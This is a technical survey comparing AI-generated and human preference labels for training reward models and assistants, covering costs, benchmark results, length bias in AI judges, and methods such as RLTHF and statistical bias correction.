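*DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, found that adding more AI labels to a fixed set of human labels hardly changed the results of standard preference training. The average PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people will like an image, stayed between 21.69 and 21.82, and quality fell noticeably with the largest number of AI labels. A method that corrects for bias in the AI labels did better. This fits the formula from *ABC-Align*, in which more AI labels reduce variance but leave bias unchanged.

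### Copying the AI's answers instead

A developer with access to a strong AI model could train an assistant to imitate that model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this often works at least as well as collecting AI preference labels.

They noticed that many open models had learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 before receiving preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement from the second step could then come from switching to a better model. To test this, they trained several base models on the same prompts in two ways:

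- Imitation followed by AI labels: the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then labelled pairs of responses to the other 90%, and the researchers trained the model on those preferences.
- Imitation only: the model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Training on AI preference labels improved most models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model, and then training on GPT-4's preference labels brought little or no further gain. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

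One paper suggests that preference labels can only reinforce responses that the assistant already produces. If a weak assistant writes two poor answers, even a perfect annotator can only pick the better of the two. In the paper's simulation, the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

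This is a strong objection to crediting AI labels with improvements that better example answers would also have produced. But the experiment doesn't compare AI labels with human ones, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to recognise a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so human preference labels may add something that human example answers lack.

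The objection also has less force when no stronger model exists to imitate. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the assistant and the AI annotator started as exactly the same model, so imitating a stronger model can't explain any improvement. The annotator rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. People judged the trained assistant more helpful than the original 66% of the time. This result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' findings, since they expect preference training to help if the assistant sometimes writes better responses than the ones it could imitate.

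One weakness of their evaluation is that the model that supplied the preference labels also judged the finished assistants. The researchers expected this to favour preference training, so its failure to win is more striking. But an assistant trained to imitate GPT-4 also learns to sound like it, and AI judges tend to favour familiar phrasing. We can't tell which effect was larger without human evaluators.

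### Reward models from careful human labels

The human labels in these comparisons mostly came from crowdworkers or volunteers. To test what more careful labelling can achieve, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset labelled by specialists following long guidelines. They evaluated the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one containing a deliberate error, and people check both responses. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

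The researchers report that one of their reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and another scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, both about ten points above the best earlier reward models in the benchmarks' own papers. The table shows both, along with models they trained from the same Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on other data.

| Training data | Labels from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
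| HelpSteer3, English part | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Only about half of the ten-point gain comes from the new data. The same starting model scores about five points lower on each benchmark when trained on the best older dataset. The rest of the gain may come from using a newer starting model, since an earlier NVIDIA reward model that scored 70.7% on RM-Bench was based on Llama 3.1 and trained on HelpSteer2 data.

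The datasets labelled only by people did better than the mixed ones, which is some evidence for careful human labelling. But the datasets also have different prompts and responses, so the table can't show how the same pairs would have performed with AI labels. Training on all the HelpSteer3 labels gave lower scores than training on the best part, so the choice of data matters at least as much as its quantity.

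Reward models trained on careful human labels can also learn to prefer longer responses. The English reward model ranked the correct response higher 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The guidelines also had a visible effect. Annotators were told to judge code on comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks measure only correctness. A reward model trained only on the code part scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the correct response had the more elaborate presentation, but 52.2%, close to chance, when the incorrect response did. This is a poor result for a model meant to check code, but it may be reasonable for an assistant whose users have to read and maintain the code.

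### Benchmark scores and better assistants

By June 2026, other models had outscored the HelpSteer3 models. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. That model has about a ninth as many parameters as the HelpSteer3 models, and its training data combines human and AI labelling. The paper's own system gives a language model a written procedure, grading criteria and tools such as a code checker, and doesn't depend on a new set of preference labels. It scored 91.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% on JudgeBench with a 27-billion-parameter judge, and 84.2% and 85.2% with a 122-billion-parameter one.

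Models trained only on human labels no longer have the top scores. This doesn't show that AI labels are better, because the systems also differ in their data, methods and starting models. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, so they provide little evidence about contested items.

A higher benchmark score for a reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant either. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites earlier research on 49 real-world scenarios, in which reward models' accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting assistants. Wang and colleagues' results also support this. They used three reward models to train copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested the assistants on Arena Hard and WildBench, where AI judges score responses to difficult user requests.

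| Reward model used | RM-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9% | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three assistants. RM-Bench may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. But the English reward model also had a stronger preference for longer answers, which AI judges often prefer too. If its assistant learned to write longer answers, the judges may have rewarded the length along with any real improvement.

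### When AI judges grade models trained on AI labels

An AI judge is even less reliable when it grades an assistant trained on the judge's own labels. Suppose users like two assistants equally, but one writes longer answers because it was trained on labels from an AI that prefers them. If the same AI judges the assistants on content for 80% of prompts, each wins half of those. If it picks the longer answer for the other 20%, the assistant trained on its labels wins every time. That assistant's overall win rate is 60%, although users see no difference. A different AI judge with the same preference for long answers would give the same result.

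Benchmarks for reward models can be circular too. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 chose the preferred response for some of the difficult pairs in RewardBench, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) notes that only AI judges had labelled the legal benchmark by Franzone and colleagues, and that there was still no legal benchmark for reward models checked by people. A reward model trained on similar AI judgements could score well on such a test by repeating the judges' mistakes.

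Lee and colleagues' results are more convincing because people made the final comparisons, though AI judgement still played a small part. The researchers picked the final version of each assistant from four candidates, partly by using a language model to judge how often each one beat the baseline. They did this for both kinds of label, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

Human evaluation can also be circular. The length adjustments in Lee and colleagues' study suggest that people who like long summaries will approve of an assistant trained on the preferences of others who like them. The form of the question can have a similar effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that whether people rated or ranked responses strongly affected the evaluation of the finished models.

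A fair test needs a standard that neither set of labels helped to define. For code and mathematics, a developer can run the program or check the answer. For helpfulness, the best available test is probably to have new evaluators from the assistant's intended users compare responses of similar length without knowing which labels each assistant was trained on.

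## What labels cost, and how to divide the work between people and AI

In Lee and colleagues' tests of summaries and helpful replies, people liked assistants trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. When the results are that close, a developer may choose labels based on price. According to published estimates, a human label costs from 11 to over 1,000 times as much as an AI label.

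Developers can also buy a mix of human and AI labels. Pooling the two kinds has mostly given disappointing results. Methods that use a few human labels to find or correct mistakes in many AI labels have done better, although much of the evidence comes from tests in which nobody collected new human labels.

### Price estimates

The newest estimates come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to compare what the same budget buys from people and from AI models. Lambert's textbook gives a range for 2026.

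| Estimate | Human | AI | Human price ÷ AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

The $1.30 figure comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from chatbots. The project paid its workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or $1.33 to $1.54 each. Banerjee and colleagues rounded down, which favours human data in their comparison.

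Careful labels probably cost much more than $1.30 a pair. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference and write out their reasons. If three annotators split $1.30, they would earn 43 cents each. If each spent ten minutes on a pair at $15 an hour, labeling the pair would cost $7.50, before the vendor took its share.

The human price also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training annotators, writing guidelines and checking the work. OpenAI paid people to practise for its summarisation project and then dismissed the weakest, so some of its spending produced no usable labels. The AI price leaves out the staff time spent writing a prompt and testing it against human labels. Neither price includes the cost of training a model, which is higher for a dataset with 127 times as many examples.

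The AI prices in the table also cover different things. Lee and colleagues relabelled existing pairs, while Banerjee and colleagues' price includes an AI-written prompt and two AI-written responses. Writing the prompts and responses cost $16 of the $1,068 they spent on helpfulness data. Labelling cost the rest because their AI annotator, Qwen-3-32B, judged every pair 32 times.

A single judgement cost about $0.0003 for helpfulness and $0.0006 for summaries. On helpfulness pairs, it matched the majority of all 32 about 92% of the time. A developer could pay for two judgements, one with the responses in each order, and get mostly the same labels for less than a tenth of the price. The other 30 judgements reduce noise but not bias.

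### What a fixed budget buys

At these prices, $1,000 buys about 769 human examples for either task. It also buys 98,000 synthetic examples for helpfulness or 51,500 for summaries.

Banerjee and colleagues tested which is the better purchase using the base versions of three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Base models predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The human data came from HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and SHP for helpfulness, and from OpenAI's 2020 project for summaries. SHP infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments.

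To make the synthetic data, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model a random persona and had it write a conversation or a Reddit-style post. The model then wrote two responses, and Qwen-3-32B chose between them.

The researchers first trained each base model to imitate the chosen responses in a dataset, then trained it on the preferences with direct preference optimization. Another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's response to each of 2,048 new prompts with one that people had preferred in HH-RLHF or OpenAI's summary data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's response. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400, $1,000 and, for human data only, $13,000. The researchers ran every combination twice.

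Most of the helpfulness gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, but at the $1,000 budget Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the synthetic examples stopped adding new information, because one small model wrote them all and one model labelled them.

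Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of HelpSteer3 hardly improved on the untrained versions. With $13,000 worth, the Llama and Qwen models beat their best results from synthetic data, but the Olmo model did not. The researchers say human data needs a budget roughly a hundred times larger to catch up, but they tested nothing between $1,000 and $13,000, so it could have caught up anywhere in that range.

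On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen, which could already summarise before training, got worse before it got better:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

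Synthetic data took Qwen past 53% within a few hundred dollars, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples at $0.0194 each. Price can't explain the whole result on summaries, because synthetic data also did better with a broadly similar number of examples.

### Why the mixtures disappointed

The same researchers split a $13,000 budget between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Because synthetic examples are so cheap, even these lopsided splits contain more synthetic examples than human ones. For helpfulness:

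| Share of budget for human data | Human examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 |

Averaged over the two runs, mixing human and synthetic data almost always gave worse results than using the better of the two alone, and sometimes worse than using either alone. With mixed data, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

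The mixtures did worse even though they kept at least 95% of the human data and added enough synthetic examples to train a good model without any human data. Losing a few hundred human examples is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Perhaps the models learned incompatible ways of writing from the two sources. The summary model trained on mixed data wrote only 37 tokens on average, compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data.

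### What the experiment compares

The synthetic and human datasets in the experiment differ in their prompts and responses as well as in who labeled them. A model trained on the human summary data learned to imitate summaries that language models wrote in 2020, while a model trained on synthetic data imitated a newer model. HelpSteer3, the human dataset that caught up, has much more recent responses than the others. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would have to ask people to judge the synthetic pairs, which at their own price would cost $13,000 for 10,000 pairs.

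The results for SHP also suggest that the responses matter. Training on it made all three models worse, even after Banerjee and colleagues restricted it to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score. They blame the preferences, because Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from SHP with either human or AI labels after correcting for length. If better labels don't help, the forum comments themselves may be poor training material.

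Starting from base models also favours whichever source provides more examples. A base model first has to learn to answer a question and stop, which it can do from any large set of decent answers, without preference labels. With the study's settings, 76 human examples give about ten weight updates at each stage of training, while 98,000 synthetic examples give over 12,000. Most developers who buy preference labels already have a working assistant, so the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data may help them less.

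An AI model also judged every result. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 50 of the same comparisons for each task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (κ = 0.58) | 60% (κ = 0.21) |
| First person and AI judge | 72% (κ = 0.43) | 78% (κ = 0.56) |
| Second person and AI judge | 76% (κ = 0.50) | 66% (κ = 0.30) |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, any of these percentages could be off by more than ten points. On summaries, the two people agreed so little that their labels are a weak standard for evaluating the judge.

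The judge's instructions for summaries also differed from those OpenAI had given its annotators. OpenAI's six criteria included style, but Banerjee and colleagues told the judge to ignore the poster's tone and voice, and to require conciseness and clean formatting. Models trained on OpenAI's labels were therefore tested against a different standard from the one they had been trained on, which may explain part of their poor performance.

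The findings are more useful for a developer choosing between complete datasets for a small model. On a budget of a few hundred dollars, synthetic data is clearly the better purchase in these tests. The tests don't show what several thousand dollars' worth of new human labels on good responses would achieve.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

If an AI annotator gets most pairs right, paying people to label all of them is wasteful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose spending human effort only on the pairs that the AI probably got wrong. Their method works like this:

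1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and the criteria for a good response.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and calculate r_chosen − r_rejected for each pair, where "chosen" means chosen by GPT-4o.
3. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from all the labels together. A difference near or below zero means that it doesn't.
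4. They reverse the labels with the most negative differences without asking anyone, and send the next-lowest group to people.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from the top of the list. Then they sort the pairs again and repeat the process.

To reduce human labeling further, the researchers run these rounds on a random quarter of the dataset, then use the final reward model to label all of it. Humans label 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of OpenAI's summary data (about 6,500 pairs).

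On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model, and on summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing the same number of pairs at random for human labelling barely helped. It was essential to repeat the human labels and leave out doubtful AI ones. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 87.7% with both steps and 75.8% without them, which was no better than using no human labels. A small number of corrections apparently has little effect among the AI labels unless the corrections get extra weight.

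At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost $130,000 with human labels alone, or about $8,800 with AI labels for all of them and human labels for 6%. The pairs sent to people are likely to be harder than average, though, and may need experts or several opinions. If human labeling cost $5 a pair, the total would be about $31,000.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because some of the "human" labels come from a model. Xu and colleagues took the labels for the selected pairs from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. Before doing so, they trained a reward model on those datasets and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summary data. They then treated the altered labels as correct.

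They did this to remove annotators' mistakes. It may have removed many, but it also removed the labels that a reward model predicts poorly, including any sincere minority preferences. The experiment therefore shows how quickly one reward model can learn to reproduce labels that another has cleaned. Accuracy near 90% would be surprising with the original labels, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

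The finished assistants point in the same direction, with the same weakness. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their responses on HH-RLHF prompts with those of the model before preference training:

| Labels used for HH-RLHF | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% random human labels | 52.5% |
| Targeted human labels | 58.1% |
| Human labels, as altered | 55.7% |
| Human labels, as collected | 51.0% |

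The original human labels did only slightly better than GPT-4o's. Reversing a quarter of the human labels added nearly five points. Much of the altered labels' advantage over GPT-4o's therefore came from the reversals rather than from the annotators.

### Using people to guide the AI annotator

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used new human judgements. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained reward models that outscored all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks.

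In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, a language model noted each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want. It also wrote a short guideline for each pair. People then used these notes to check a selection of pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

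The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each test pair the model got wrong, they looked up eight similar unchecked pairs. For each one it got right, they looked up 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right response. That meant four pairs when p was 60% and one when it was 90%. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

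In the second stage, which involved no people, the best reward model so far checked the remaining pairs, and language models judged those where it disagreed with the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, provided another consistency check.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the first stage separately. Filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A further experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

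| What annotators saw or used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Unaided people added little more than language models did. The three groups of annotated pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so these two gains are hard to tell apart. The gain was clearly larger when people had the means to check an answer, and most of the value came from giving them those means.

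The experiment doesn't show that a person has to do the checking, because the language models that filtered pairs on their own apparently had no search engine or way to run code. An AI annotator with those tools, particularly a more recent one, might close much of the gap.

The researchers also found that more data doesn't make up for poor labels. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial model, while a model trained on 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which was about nine times its size.

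### Correcting the AI's average lean

A developer can also leave the individual AI labels unchanged and correct for their overall bias. Suppose an AI annotator prefers the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs, and people label a random sample of 500 of them. In that sample, the AI prefers the longer response in 72% of pairs and people prefer it in 60%. The AI's rate is 12 points too high, so the estimate of how often people would prefer the longer response in the whole set is 70 − 12 = 58%.

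*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same idea to the penalty that a model minimises during training:

corrected penalty = average penalty with AI labels − average of (penalty with AI label − penalty with human label)

The first average covers all the AI-labelled pairs, and the second covers only the pairs with both human and AI labels. If the human-labelled pairs came from a different language model, the method weights them to compensate.

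This makes each human label more useful. Under the paper's formula for the error, if AI labels are plentiful, n human labels are equivalent to n/ν ordinary ones, where ν is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels differ. PaLM 2 differed from people on 22% of OpenAI's summary pairs, so each human label would be equivalent to about 4.5 ordinary ones. If a worse AI annotator differed on 40%, each would be equivalent to 2.5.

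In the main tests, the researchers simulated an AI annotator by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in existing datasets, and also kept the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model served as the AI annotator and a larger one stood in for the human. The table gives the win rates of the resulting assistants, as judged by AI models.

| Test | Labels pooled | Bias corrected | True labels for all pairs |
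|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and true labels when the errors were random, and about 60% when they came from the small model. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because a real annotator's errors follow a pattern. The comparison lacks an assistant trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.

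The correction works best when people label a random sample. It doesn't combine easily with sending doubtful pairs to people, because those pairs would make the AI annotator look worse than it is. The researchers leave selective sampling methods to future work.

### Pooling and weighting on the same data

Driss and colleagues compared pooling and weighting on real labels. They trained reward models on 45,000 labels from Arena users, on 110,000 Gemini 3 Flash labels for other Arena pairs, and on both together. Without weights, the pooled labels did better than Gemini's alone but no better than the human labels alone, even though the pool was more than three times as large. With weights learned from a small trusted set, the combination did better than either source alone.

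This helps explain why the mixtures failed and other methods did better. In all the pooled experiments, an AI label counted as much as a human one, so the cheaper AI labels could outweigh the human ones on the pairs where the AI was wrong. The more successful methods use human labels to decide which AI labels to trust and by how much. The ablation in *RLTHF* shows the same contrast within one method, since the targeted human labels barely helped until the researchers gave them extra weight.

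Unequal weight doesn't fully explain the results of Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, which were still disappointing at the 99% split, where synthetic examples made up only 56% of the helpfulness data. The responses in their human and synthetic examples also differed in style and quality. Driss and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing all their pairs from Arena.

The trusted set can be small. Driss and colleagues had a limited number of expert-quality pairs in science, mathematics and coding. For every number of pairs they tried, reserving 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest gave better results than training on all of them. At $10 each, 250 labels would cost $2,500. The researchers also learned a rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. They fitted the rule using a reward model with half a billion parameters, and it worked on new pairs and improved models with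 up to 7 billion parameters.

Discarding labels instead of weighting them could teach a reward model to favour length. In their comparison, when older selection methods kept only a small share of the pairs, the remaining preferences tended to favour longer responses.

### Finding errors or contested items

An AI label that looks doubtful may be wrong, or the item may be one that people disagree about. Having a person relabel the item fixes a wrong label, but if people disagree about the item, it only replaces the AI's preference with one person's.

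*RLTHF* can't tell the two apart because it looks for labels that don't fit the AI annotator's own pattern. If GPT-4o usually prefers fuller answers but chose the shorter of the two about boiling an egg, the reward model will score the longer one higher and the label will look suspicious. The method may then reverse the label without consulting anyone, even though Anna would have agreed with GPT-4o.

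It can also miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o favours longer responses even when they are worse, the reward model learns this preference, so the wrong labels get large positive differences and go into the trusted group. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from this group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. A check of that size would reveal a badly chosen prompt but could easily miss a moderate bias towards length.

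Liu and colleagues' approach is better at finding consistent errors, because it tests the reward model against human judgements and looks for more pairs like the ones the model gets wrong. But its second stage also favours labels that fit the majority pattern. In an experimental version, they reversed discarded labels and added them to the training data, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong. We can learn little about contested pairs from this gain, because few of these benchmarks cover them.

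Statistical correction works without identifying which individual labels are wrong. If 60% of a representative group of people prefer one kind of response and the AI always chooses it, the correction moves the model towards a 60% preference for it. The result depends on who those people are, just as the weights learned by Driss and colleagues depend on who labelled the trusted set.

A developer can estimate how many doubtful labels are errors by asking five people to judge a sample of them independently. If the AI label is wrong and each person has a 10% chance of making a mistake, at least four of the five will choose the response the AI rejected 92% of the time. If people are evenly divided, that will happen only 19% of the time.

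Suppose it happens on 110 of 200 doubtful pairs, or 55%. If every pair is either a plain AI error or evenly contested, the share of errors x satisfies

0.92x + 0.19(1 − x) = 0.55

which gives x ≈ 0.5, so about half the pairs are errors. Real pairs will fall between these two types, and five labels can't classify any single pair with confidence. The test takes 1,000 labels, which would cost $1,300 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. A developer who finds that most of the doubtful pairs are contested can keep all five labels for each of them and train on the split.
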